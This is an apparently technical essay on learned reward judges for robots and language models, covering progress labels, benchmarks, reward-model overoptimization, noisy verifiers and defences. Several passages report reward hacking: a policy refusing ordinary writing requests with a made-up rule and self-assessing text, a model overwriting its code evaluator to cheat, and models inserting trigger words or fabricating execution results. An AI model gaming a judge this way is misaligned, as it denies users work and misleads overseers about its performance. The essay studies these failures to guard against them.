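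Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, had to write such decisions down, because they don't follow from an instruction such as "move the monkey onto the towel". They scored robot runs from 1 to 5, where 4 means that the robot missed one minor requirement, and used a language model to check the scores. In the model's prompt, they wrote that failing to let go of the object can count as minor if the right object ends up in the right place. They also told the model to treat a towel and a napkin as the same thing if their colour and position match, but not a toy cheese and a sandwich slice.

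### What judges output and what they are given

| Output | Question in the letter task | Possible sources of training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Is the letter locked in the cabinet? | A person or a program marks each finished run |
| Progress | How much of the task is done? | A scoring rubric, marked stages, or the time elapsed in successful videos |
| Preference between two states | Which state is closer to done? | A person or a model picks one, or the later frame of a successful video counts as closer |

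A judge that outputs only success or failure gives every failure the same score, however close it came. A preference ranks states but doesn't give the size of the gap between them. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) therefore trains a judge to output a signed fraction. A positive output is the fraction of the remaining progress that the robot has just made, and a negative output is the fraction of its earlier progress that it has just lost. If progress is 0.6, an output of +0.5 raises it to 0.8 and an output of −0.5 lowers it to 0.3. Updating progress step by step would let small errors add up over a long run, so the system averages the result with two other estimates, one measured from the initial state and one from the goal state.

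Judges can also compare whole runs. *Robometer* (2026), which was tested against RARM in the experiments described earlier, learns partly from comparisons between trajectories. It flags a failure when its progress estimate drops sharply or stalls.

Judges also differ in what they receive besides the robot's behaviour. A judge with only an instruction could accept the mail slot or the fireproof cabinet, since neither contradicts the words, but it has to guess whatever the words leave out. RARM's comparator has only a recording, which identifies the drawer the designer meant but also includes the chair, the lights and the route. A judge with both could use the instruction to work out which features of the recording matter. ExpRL's judge is of this kind, since it sees a mathematics problem and a reference solution.

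### Elapsed time as a label

The easiest progress label to produce is the time elapsed in a successful video, as a fraction of its length. A frame 15 seconds into a 60-second video gets 0.25. Nobody has to watch the videos to label them, so the method can use any large collection of successful runs. But it assumes that each run succeeded and advanced at a steady rate, and that each moment looks different from every other.

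The demonstrator in the 60-second letter run spent 20 seconds looking for the key, so elapsed-time labels count the search as a third of the task. *UR-VC* (2026) describes two consequences. Within a run, the label rises by the same amount at every frame, so the difference between successive labels can't distinguish a useful action from a stall or a slipping fold of cloth. Between runs, a state close to completion in a slow run can have a lower label than a less advanced state in a fast one. A network trained on many runs may average out some of these errors, but it can't learn from the labels that a delay common to every run was wasted time.

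*Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) tests what happens when the same scenes recur with different labels. The trained monitor's predictions showed no correlation with the labels, even though it received the step number as an input and could have used it to fit them. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary tasks, because it suggests that the monitor there responds to the scene rather than the step number.

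*Event2Reward* (2026) keeps elapsed time for successful segments and adds a label for whether progress is increasing, stable or decreasing. It builds three histories that end on the same frame with the same progress value but have different trends, so the network has to learn the trend separately from the value.

Successful videos also lack the states that an agent gets into early in training. *TimeRewarder* (2025), which learns the distance in time between pairs of frames, warns that a judge trained only on successes may overrate failures or underrate successes on unfamiliar behaviour.

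### Lowering scores on unfamiliar states

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, try to correct overrated failures while the agent trains. Their judge sees three images: the start, the goal and the present. For frames i, g and j of an expert video, the label is

(j − i) / (g − i).

Because the images specify the task, one judge can work for many tasks. It outputs a mean and a spread that reflects its uncertainty, and the agent's reward is the mean minus a penalty that grows with the spread.

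During training, the judge keeps learning from the expert videos with the usual labels. It also learns from the agent's own runs, where the target for each frame is 0.9 times the judge's current score. A frame that scores 0.8 gets a target of 0.72. If the judge fits that target and the agent reaches the same state again, the next target is about 0.65. The expert labels keep scores from falling for states that resemble the expert's, while the scores of other states continue to fall. Ayalew and colleagues call this push-back.

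They tested it on six simulated Meta-World tasks, using 100 successful runs per task as expert data and replacing the environment's reward with the judge's score. It beat the rival methods on most tasks, and on opening a drawer and hammering it overtook them within the first tenth of training. Push-back helped most on hammering and opening a door. Since the agent received no success signal, these experiments test whether the method can specify the tasks, and the results are encouraging.

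The exception was the point-reaching task. The agent reached a high success rate after a tenth of the training, but then its return, measured by the environment's own reward, declined. The decline was milder without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the judge kept lowering the agent's scores even after its behaviour resembled the expert's. If so, push-back made the score fail the second test of specification, because the score stopped favouring the intended behaviour as training continued.

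For physical robots, Ayalew and colleagues trained the judge on about 1.29 million frames of people working in kitchens and then froze it. On recorded attempts to open a drawer, it separated successes from failures more clearly than two earlier judges did. They then trained policies on 40 demonstrations per task, half of them failures, and used the judge's score to weight each demonstrated action. These policies succeeded more often than the alternatives on all four tasks. But the result is weak evidence that the score could define the task, because this training only imitates recorded actions and involves no search for states that the judge overrates. Ayalew and colleagues consider the method unsuited to cyclic tasks because it assumes linear progress.

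### Making failures out of successes

Lee and colleagues trained their judge on failures before using it to train any policy. Public robot data consists mostly of successes, so they created unsuccessful examples by changing either the instruction or the video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success if that was the instruction. The same video is partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot moved the pepper, and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Cutting a successful video short turns it into an incomplete attempt. Language models wrote the new instructions and checked the labels. Together with RoboArena, a set of real successes and failures scored by people, these examples brought the training set to about 45,000.

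The judge scores a finished run from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 runs whose labels a person had confirmed. The table gives the average distance between each model's scores and the labels, so lower is better.

| Judge | All test data | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
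| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its accuracy, because the same model had filtered the labels, which kept examples it disagreed with out of the test. RoboReward's average error varied widely across data sources, with 0.10 on one and 1.39 on another, which shows a two-armed robot.

The manufactured failures also helped less than the overall figures suggest. Without them, the average error of a smaller version of RoboReward rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but on RoboArena, where the failures are real, the error was about the same without them (0.797) as with them (0.806). Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena, which uses a single type of robot, has too little variety to teach general judging. They may be right, but the rest of the test uses failures manufactured in the same way as those in the training data, so the test doesn't measure how well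 the judge recognises real failures on other robots.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a frontier model trained for robotics and progress estimation, made errors that a person would easily catch. It gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that missed the handle and left the drawer closed, but 2 out of 5 to one that opened the drawer. It also gave full marks to a robot that held the toy monkey above the towel. When asked to describe the missed grasp, it wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and the arm pulled. Lee and colleagues suggest that it described what typically happens, based on partial evidence.

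They then trained a physical robot arm on each judge's score, starting from a policy already trained on other tasks. They used a reward from a person as the standard. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward | Move the monkey onto the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

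The two judges' rewards used no outcome check, so here a judge with only an instruction specified a task well enough for a robot to improve greatly at it. The 25-point gap on the monkey task roughly measures how much that judge's errors hurt performance, although 20 trials leave a lot of uncertainty. The test was also gentle, since training lasted 6,000 steps, in runs of up to 70, and the learner adjusted only the random input to a fixed policy, as in RARM's experiments with physical robots.

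In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate judges produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 across several versions of a judge and three tasks. A judge trained to output progress also led to much better results than one trained to output success or failure. The correlation between judge accuracy and policy quality may not hold under longer training.

### Reading progress from the probability of a word

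A general model may be able to judge a video better than it can score it numerically. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) gives a video-language model the run so far, followed by a statement that the run completes the task. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word would be "True", so a rise in probability from 1% to 50% lifts the score from −4.6 to −0.7. The method needs no labels or reward training.

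Chen and colleagues compared TOPReward with Robometer and with GVL, which asks a model to write a progress value for each of several shuffled frames. They used 497 successful runs of 113 real tasks and measured the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames, where 1 is a perfect match. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, TOPReward scored 0.942 and GVL 0.316. Robometer, which had reward training, unlike TOPReward, scored 0.858. But the result depends on the model and the format of the question. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a different collection of runs, TOPReward scored 0.430 and GVL 0.572. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the chat formatting that Gemini's interface imposes.

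A score that simply rose with time would get 1 on this measure whatever the video showed, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether the instruction mattered. On 150 successful runs, the average score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with one from another task, which means the right instruction made "True" about 29 times as likely in a typical run. In a separate test of matching 20 videos to 20 instructions, where chance is 0.05, TOPReward reached 0.42 and Robometer 0.149.

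Runs also have to be compared by their raw scores, not their progress curves, because Chen and colleagues rescale each curve so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Even a failed run therefore reaches 1 at its best moment. To detect success, they combined several such probabilities into a separate score. This score was higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model and 96.5% of the time with a larger one.

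There is less evidence from policies. For each of six tasks, Chen and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations and gave more weight to the steps where the score rose. Robots trained on the weighted demonstrations completed about 68% of the subtasks, against 48% for plain behaviour cloning, with 10 trials per task. The weights were always positive and never above 2, so the judge could only change how strongly the robot imitated each step. The experiment didn't test what a robot would do if it were free to maximise the probability of "True".

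### Progress through errors and recovery

Frame order is a poor standard for progress when a robot makes a mistake and recovers. If the true progress values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, a judge that outputs those values gets a rank correlation of 0.8 with time, while a judge that outputs only the elapsed time gets 1. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReSTEP, a benchmark for such cases. It contains 3,156 runs by a physical robot that either turns and pushes parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. In 263 runs, the robot makes a mistake, such as dropping an object, and then recovers. Most of those mistakes come from runs in which a person stepped in to correct a policy.

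Annotators marked the stages of each run and the frames where something went wrong. Each stage has a fixed share of the total progress, and the progress label normally rises steadily through it. During a mistake, the label falls as fast as it had been rising, or more slowly if it would otherwise drop below zero. It then rises faster so that it reaches the right value at the end of the stage.

Suppose the letter robot takes 100 frames to carry the letter from the desk to the cabinet, while its progress label rises from 0.25 to 0.5. After 40 frames, at 0.35, it drops the letter, and the mistake lasts 20 frames. The label falls to 0.30 over those frames, then rises at twice the original rate to reach 0.5 by frame 100. Without the correction, it would have reached 0.40 by the end of the mistake. The label is right to fall, but the size of the drop is a convention. Because the robot has lost its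 hold on the letter, a designer might set the label below 0.30, closer to 0. Wang and colleagues accept that these labels are only a proxy.

Their judge, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier frames and assigns a probability to each of 201 levels of progress. A closed drawer, for example, may look the same before the letter goes in (progress 0) and after (0.75). Averaging the two levels would give 0.375, which matches neither stage. REMORA instead picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test runs contained mistakes, this rule had an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.060 for the median.

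SARM, an earlier judge trained on the same labels, had an error of 0.035 on that task and ranked the frames slightly better than REMORA. REMORA's clearest advantage in accuracy was on parcels (0.011 against 0.018), where only one of 196 test runs contained a mistake. These averages also barely reflect how the judges score the mistakes themselves, which take up about 3% of the annotated frames in the bottle data. Every run in ReSTEP ends in success, so the benchmark can't test whether a judge recognises a lasting failure. Wang and colleagues also didn't train a policy on REMORA's score.

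### The policy's own successes as references

A reference can come from the policy itself instead of a demonstrator. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets a policy attempt a task many times and uses the successful attempts to score the failed ones. A network trained on large amounts of video turns each attempt into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups similar successes together. A successful attempt earns a reward of 1, while a failed one earns a reward between 0 and 1 that is higher the closer it lies to the centre of the nearest group.

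This relaxes the fourth premise, that every acceptable outcome resembles a reference state. If the letter robot finds the mail slot by chance and succeeds, that run can become a reference, and later attempts can earn credit for approaching it. Fei and colleagues gave their policy one demonstration per task and found that it later reached for objects along new paths and gripped them in new places.

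The test on recorded data used 700 successes and 300 failures. On the successes, the score's rank correlation with frame order was 0.998, against 0.957 for a version built on ImageBind, a general-purpose network, and 0.125 for one that compared pixels. The successes had been selected for steady progress, the case in which frame order is a fair standard. The choice of network mattered more in training than these correlations suggest, since the policy trained with ImageBind levelled off at about 85% success.

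The full method raised the success rate on the 40 simulated tasks of the LIBERO benchmark from 48.9% to 99.2%. SimpleVLA-RL, an earlier system rewarded only for success, reached 96.9% with the same kinds of input. Fei and colleagues also found that policies learned faster with their method than from outcomes alone, especially on long tasks.

All of these simulated gains depend on the environment's check of whether each attempt succeeded. That check selects the references and ensures that no failure earns as much reward as a success, so it defines the task, and the judge guides the policy towards it. The letter robot's designer has no such check. If she used a judge to decide which attempts succeeded, and it accepted one that ended with the drawer unlocked, that run would become a reference, and later attempts would earn reward for resembling it.

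## What happens when a policy is trained against a learned judge

A judge that wrongly accepts only one recorded run in a thousand can still be unsafe to train on, because that rate describes the behaviour in the recordings, and training changes the behaviour. Training makes whatever the judge scores highly more common, including the runs it scores highly by mistake.

### A one-in-a-thousand error

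Suppose the letter robot starts with three kinds of run. In 10% of runs it locks the letter away, and the judge accepts 80% of these, so honest success gets an average reward of 0.8. In 0.1% of runs it leaves the drawer looking locked when it isn't, and the judge accepts all of these, for a reward of 1.0. All other runs fail and get a reward of 0. After an amount t of training with learning rate η, each kind's share is its initial share multiplied by exp(ηt × reward), rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%.

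The ratio of fooling runs to honest successes is therefore

(0.001 / 0.1) × exp((1.0 − 0.8)ηt) = 0.01 × exp(0.2ηt).

It reaches 1 when exp(0.2ηt) = 100, which is at ηt = ln(100) / 0.2, or about 23.

| ηt | Honest success | Fools the judge | Other failures | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 0.08 |
| 8 | 94% | 5% | 1% | 0.80 |
| 23 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 40 | 3% | 97% | 0% | 0.99 |

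Honest success becomes more common only while it scores above the policy's average. The average passes honest success's score of 0.8 just after ηt = 8, and the share of honest successes falls from then on. The judge's average score rises throughout, so a designer who watches only that score sees steady improvement. The judge is correct on 98% of runs at the start and 3% at ηt = 40, although the judge hasn't changed.

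The fooling behaviour has an advantage because the judge rejects some honest successes. If the judge accepted every honest success, both behaviours would score 1.0 and honest success would stay a hundred times as common as fooling.

This formula simplifies real training. Real training uses a limited sample of runs, and making one behaviour more likely can also change how likely others are. A behaviour that starts at one in a thousand may never become common. The example shows only that a behaviour that starts out rare won't necessarily stay rare.

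### Over-optimising a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a learned reward model. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold standard in their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they then optimised a policy against the smaller models, its gold-standard score rose at first and later fell.

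They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Let d be its square root. One way of optimising is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Relative to the starting policy, the gold-standard score then follows

R = d(α − βd),

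where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the best distance loses the entire gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d).

Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher score but peaked at almost the same distance.

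Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for example, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length where they stop being better. Random noise in the scores doesn't explain the fall. In a simple model where the judge's score is the true score plus independent noise, choosing high-scoring answers still raises the true score, though by less than it raises the judge's score.

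Later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem in those methods and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold standard with 70 billion parameters and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula also includes how much preference data the judge trained on, and explains 97 to 99% of the variation in their results.

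Using a model in place of the truth leaves out errors in the labels, which may not match what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people giving the feedback mistook this for grasping, so even a judge that copied them perfectly would have repeated the mistake.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Some newer judges write out their reasoning before they give a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this makes them safer to train against. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers to users' requests from 0 to 9. They trained much smaller judges to predict its scores. The non-reasoning judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges had 1.7 to 8 billion and, in the main version, also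 learned from the gold standard's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained three language models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and used the gold standard to score the models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold standard on recorded answers, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, and what happened when a policy was trained against it.

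| Judge | Agreement | Result of training a policy against it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Same, with the gold standard's scoring criteria for each request | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, without the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | 85.9 | High gold-standard score |
| Reasoning, 8 billion | 89.3 | High gold-standard score |

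A judge's agreement on recorded answers did not reliably predict the result of training against it. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, and the one with the lowest didn't appear to. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges of every size ended with high scores from their own judge and poor scores from the gold standard. With a larger judge, the gold-standard score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell. The smallest reasoning judge also led to a decline, though a milder one.

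The high scores in the last two rows were misleading, as Liu and colleagues found when they read the outputs. A policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary writing requests, cite a made-up rule against the requests, and add text that assessed the refusal as correct. It did this consistently in the 100 or so outputs they inspected. The gold standard's instructions already warned against manipulation, and rewriting them to target this trick didn't help.

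The trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used as a judge in training. The Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, meaning GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about nine times in ten, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Liu and colleagues trained another policy against a judge that compares pairs of answers. It learned related tricks and scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. A second judge is a weak check on the first when the same outputs fool both.

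The gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy. An experiment that stopped at 600 steps would have missed the fast rise. This is a reason for caution about the short robot experiments described earlier, in which judges appeared to specify their tasks well. Policies that started from the two other language models never did as well on Arena-Hard-V2, so what a policy discovers also depends on the model it starts from.

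### Which errors slow learning and which redirect it

Many judge errors do less damage than this. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, analyse a checker that accepts wrong answers at a fixed rate ρ₀ and rejects right ones at a fixed rate ρ₁. If R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

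(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)R* + ρ₀.

If the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers (ρ₀ = 0.1) and rejects 20% of right ones (ρ₁ = 0.2), right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but right answers still earn more, so the policy learns the same thing more slowly. This holds whenever the two error rates add up to less than 1.

Suppose the judge in the letter example had made just as many false positives at the start, but had instead scattered them at random over all the failures. Each kind of failure would then score about 0.001 on average, and honest success would still score higher however long training lasted. The robot could never learn to trigger the errors, because nothing it did would make them more likely.

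When the error rates are known, subtracting ρ₀ from the reward and dividing by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ corrects for them. In the numerical example, an accepted answer then gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, so the average reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Cai and colleagues also give a correction that needs only ρ₁, which they estimate by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. On competition mathematics, this correction improved average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over an uncorrected rule-based checker, depending on the model. Using a language model's verdict directly as the reward did worse than the rule-based checker for all four models they trained. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 8.7% after this training, down from 12.6% before it.

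No correction of this kind would help the letter robot, because subtracting one number from every score and dividing by another still leaves 1.0 above 0.8. Cai and colleagues tested errors that depended on an answer's format. Uncorrected training pushed accuracy below its starting point, while both corrections worked well. But only the rate of wrongful rejection varied with the format, so no format made a wrong answer more likely to pass.

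In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid. They trained two small language models on sums with several decimal numbers and added faults to a perfect checker.

| Fault | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Learns more slowly, ends at about the same level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Learns more slowly, ends at about the same level |
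| Rejects every answer written in English | Learns after a longer delay |
| Accepts near misses | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses |

The models learned to get around wrongful rejections. When the checker rejected English, one model switched to Chinese and the other repeated English words in a way that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both could then learn the arithmetic.

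False positives were more harmful, and how harmful depended on what came with them. A model that learned to write "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning. A model that learned to write "python" produced code-like text and made up the result of running it. Egashira and colleagues therefore measure whether outputs that contain a trigger tend to be right more or less often than the model's other outputs. Common triggers that went with wrong answers caused collapse, and common triggers that went with right answers caused a plateau. (Once the checker accepts nearly everything, it provides hardly any signal to learn from.)

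Rare triggers that accompanied wrong answers mostly disappeared during training, even though they appeared in at least 5% of the starting model's outputs. This limits how far the overtaking example applies. But in these experiments a right answer earned as much reward as a trigger, so the triggers lacked the advantage that the letter robot's trick gained from the judge's wrongful rejections.

A lower error rate didn't always mean less harm either. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first. But the models ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed all their answers in one direction.

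*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors and similarly concludes that an error's rate matters less than whether the policy can find and repeat it. But random errors can still harm training. In a study it cites by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76% on a set of mathematics problems with clean rewards and 72% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

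According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, whereas language-model judges tend to err by accepting wrong ones. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, one of the studies they review, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers. They also cite a judge that caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. That measurement involved no training, but it suggests that a judge's accuracy can fall as a policy improves. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

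### Four defences

The overtaking example gives a rough way to compare defences. Each row changes one thing about it.

| Change | When fooling runs outnumber honest successes |
|---|---|
| No defence | ηt = 23 |
| Penalty of 0.1 per unit of KL divergence | Never, because the policy settles at the mix for ηt = 10 |
| Retrained judge rejects this trick but misses one a hundred times rarer | ηt = 46 |
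| Gate withholds reward from half of the fooling runs | Never |
| Gate withholds reward from a quarter of accepted honest runs instead | ηt = 12 |
| Reference helps the judge accept 95% of honest runs | ηt = 92 |

**Limiting drift from the starting policy.** In the example, a penalty of β per unit of KL divergence makes the policy settle at the mix for ηt = 1/β. Honest successes make up 93% of runs at β = 0.1 and 3% at β = 0.025. The penalty therefore works like stopping early. Gao and colleagues found much the same in practice. The penalty didn't improve the gold-standard score at any given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty didn't prevent reward hacking under non-reasoning judges.

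Choosing the right β requires knowing when the true score starts to fall, which the judge's score doesn't show. The defence also relies on the starting policy succeeding honestly more often than it cheats. On a hard task it may cheat more often, and staying close to it then preserves the cheating.

**Updating the judge during training.** A trick becomes easier to find as the policy uses it more often. At ηt = 8, about one run in twenty fools the judge, so a person who checks a hundred runs will probably see several cases. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold-standard score, assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round.

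Gupta and Joshi report that in *AdvJudge-Zero*, retraining judges on tricks known to fool them cut the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without retraining. A new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31% of the time.

Retraining the judge also needs labels from a source that the policy can't fool, such as a careful inspection or a later outcome. Liu and colleagues' gold standard couldn't have supplied them, because it accepted the deceptive outputs too. A correction without new labels, like the one in PROGRESSOR, may also lower the scores of real successes. Even a perfect checker has to be used often enough. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, models that would have levelled off learned normally, but preventing a collapse took a correct check on every second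 step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger alongside sound reasoning.

RARM's gate and the penalty for disagreement between networks both withhold reward when confidence is low. This turns some false positives into false negatives, which usually helps because false negatives mostly slow learning. In the example, the gate has to stop just over a fifth of the runs that fool the judge to bring those runs' average reward below 0.8. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result from Egashira and colleagues' experiments, where the models didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

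But a gate that mostly stops honest runs makes the overtaking happen sooner. It also doesn't catch the judge's confident errors, which are the kind that the most effective tricks are likely to cause. Agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than it seems. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together were worth only about two independent votes.

A reference solution helped ExpRL's larger judge recognise right and wrong answers in mathematics. In the letter example, a judge that recognises honest success better delays the point where the trick overtakes it to ηt = 92, but the trick still scores higher. A reference stops the trick only if the judge actually compares the run with it in the respect that matters. Gupta and Joshi report that judges could accept a response containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, even when they had the right answer for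 comparison. Averaged over such tricks, the false-positive rate was 81% for Llama-3-70B and 15% for GPT-4o. When Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became one such phrase.

### Pursuing the goal or the judge's approval

Here, a policy pursues the goal if it keeps locking the letter away even where the judge would accept less, and it pursues approval if it follows the judge's verdict wherever that verdict differs from the truth. Both terms describe a policy's behaviour across many situations, without any assumption about what a neural network wants.

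As long as the verdict is correct, the two policies can behave identically. Suppose the only way the robot has found to make the drawer look locked is to lock it. Both policies turn the key and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either one. They behave differently only when the robot finds a key position that makes the drawer look locked but leaves the bolt open. Until then, the designer can't tell which policy they have from more successful runs of the same kind.

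A long stretch of good behaviour can mislead. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Wu and Tang in which a language model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. The model's first attempts to cheat failed, and it went back to solving the problems. Later it succeeded, and from then on it cheated almost every time. One model ended with a cheating rate of 99.9% and solved 1.2% of the problems. Tests run while it was still solving the problems would have suggested that it was pursuing the goal.

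The letter robot's designer could test for the difference using a case where she knows the judge is wrong. She could jam the bolt so the drawer looks locked, let the robot finish, and pull the handle herself. This would show how the robot responds to an error she knows about, but the robot may have found others during training.

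## Judges trained on later outcomes

The designer can find out how a run really ended by pulling the drawer handle afterward. If she did this after several hundred runs, she could use the results to train a judge to predict, from a state in the middle of a run, whether the letter would end up locked away. The judge's labels would come from what happened later, not from a recording or anyone's opinion of the state.

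### Progress as a change in expected outcome

So far, "progress" has meant an advance along a recorded path or through its stages. With a judge trained on later outcomes, it can also mean a rise in the expected final outcome. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the robot has picked up the letter but left the key in the desk. If it puts the letter down to get the key, the scene looks more like the start of the recording, so its progress along the recording falls from 0.25 to 0, even though success may now be far more likely.

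How much more likely depends on who acts afterwards, so the definition has to name a policy. Let V(s) be the probability that this policy completes the task from state s. Let Q(s, a) be the same probability if action a comes first and the policy then takes over. The progress made by the action, usually called its advantage, is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose the named policy fetches the key one time in three. It succeeds in 80% of the runs where it fetches the key and in 20% of the runs where it walks off without it. Then V(s) is 0.4, so fetching the key counts as progress of +0.4 and walking off as −0.2.

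Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used this definition in *Rewarding Progress* to train language models to solve mathematics problems. They call the named policy the prover. To estimate its value at some point in a solution, they let the prover finish the solution several times and count the correct answers. A model called a process advantage verifier learns to predict the resulting advantages. The policy being trained earns a reward for a correct final answer plus a weighted reward for the progress of each step.

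The choice of prover doesn't affect which solutions earn the most total progress. Each step of a written solution has a definite result, so the value after one step is also the value before the next. When the steps' progress is added up, these intermediate values cancel, as in the shaping theorem, and the total is the final outcome minus V at the start. If V starts at 0.4, every correct solution totals 0.6 and every wrong one −0.4. Another prover would shift both totals by the same amount. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove more generally that any policy's advantages can serve as an optimal reward for steps.

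They also prove that using Q as the reward can lead to worse policies. Setlur and colleagues saw this with strong provers, where the trained models learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a rephrasing, so every rephrasing had a high Q. Like the value rule in the letter example, Q rewards a good position even when the latest step didn't improve it.

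### Choosing the prover

A prover can define progress correctly and still give the policy almost nothing to learn from. If the prover is so weak that it fails from almost any state, or so strong that it almost always succeeds, hardly any step changes its chance of success. The policy can't usefully serve as its own prover either, because standard algorithms already credit each step by its effect on the policy's success.

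Setlur and colleagues recommend a prover that makes several attempts and keeps the best. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the best of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, provided that the correct answer can be identified. For example, if a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 15% after another, the best of four attempts succeeds about 19% and 48% of the time, respectively.

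| Prover | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| Best of 4 | 19% | 48% | 29 points |
| Best of 64 | 96% | 100% | 4 points |

The experiments, on Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, first used the verifier to guide a search for solutions at test time. For the smallest model, best-of-4 sampling made a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a fifth or a sixth of the samples. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better of the two provers tested, even for training the 9-billion-parameter model, although the policies it helped train soon surpassed it. This is another difference from imitation, where a weaker teacher usually limits the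 learner.

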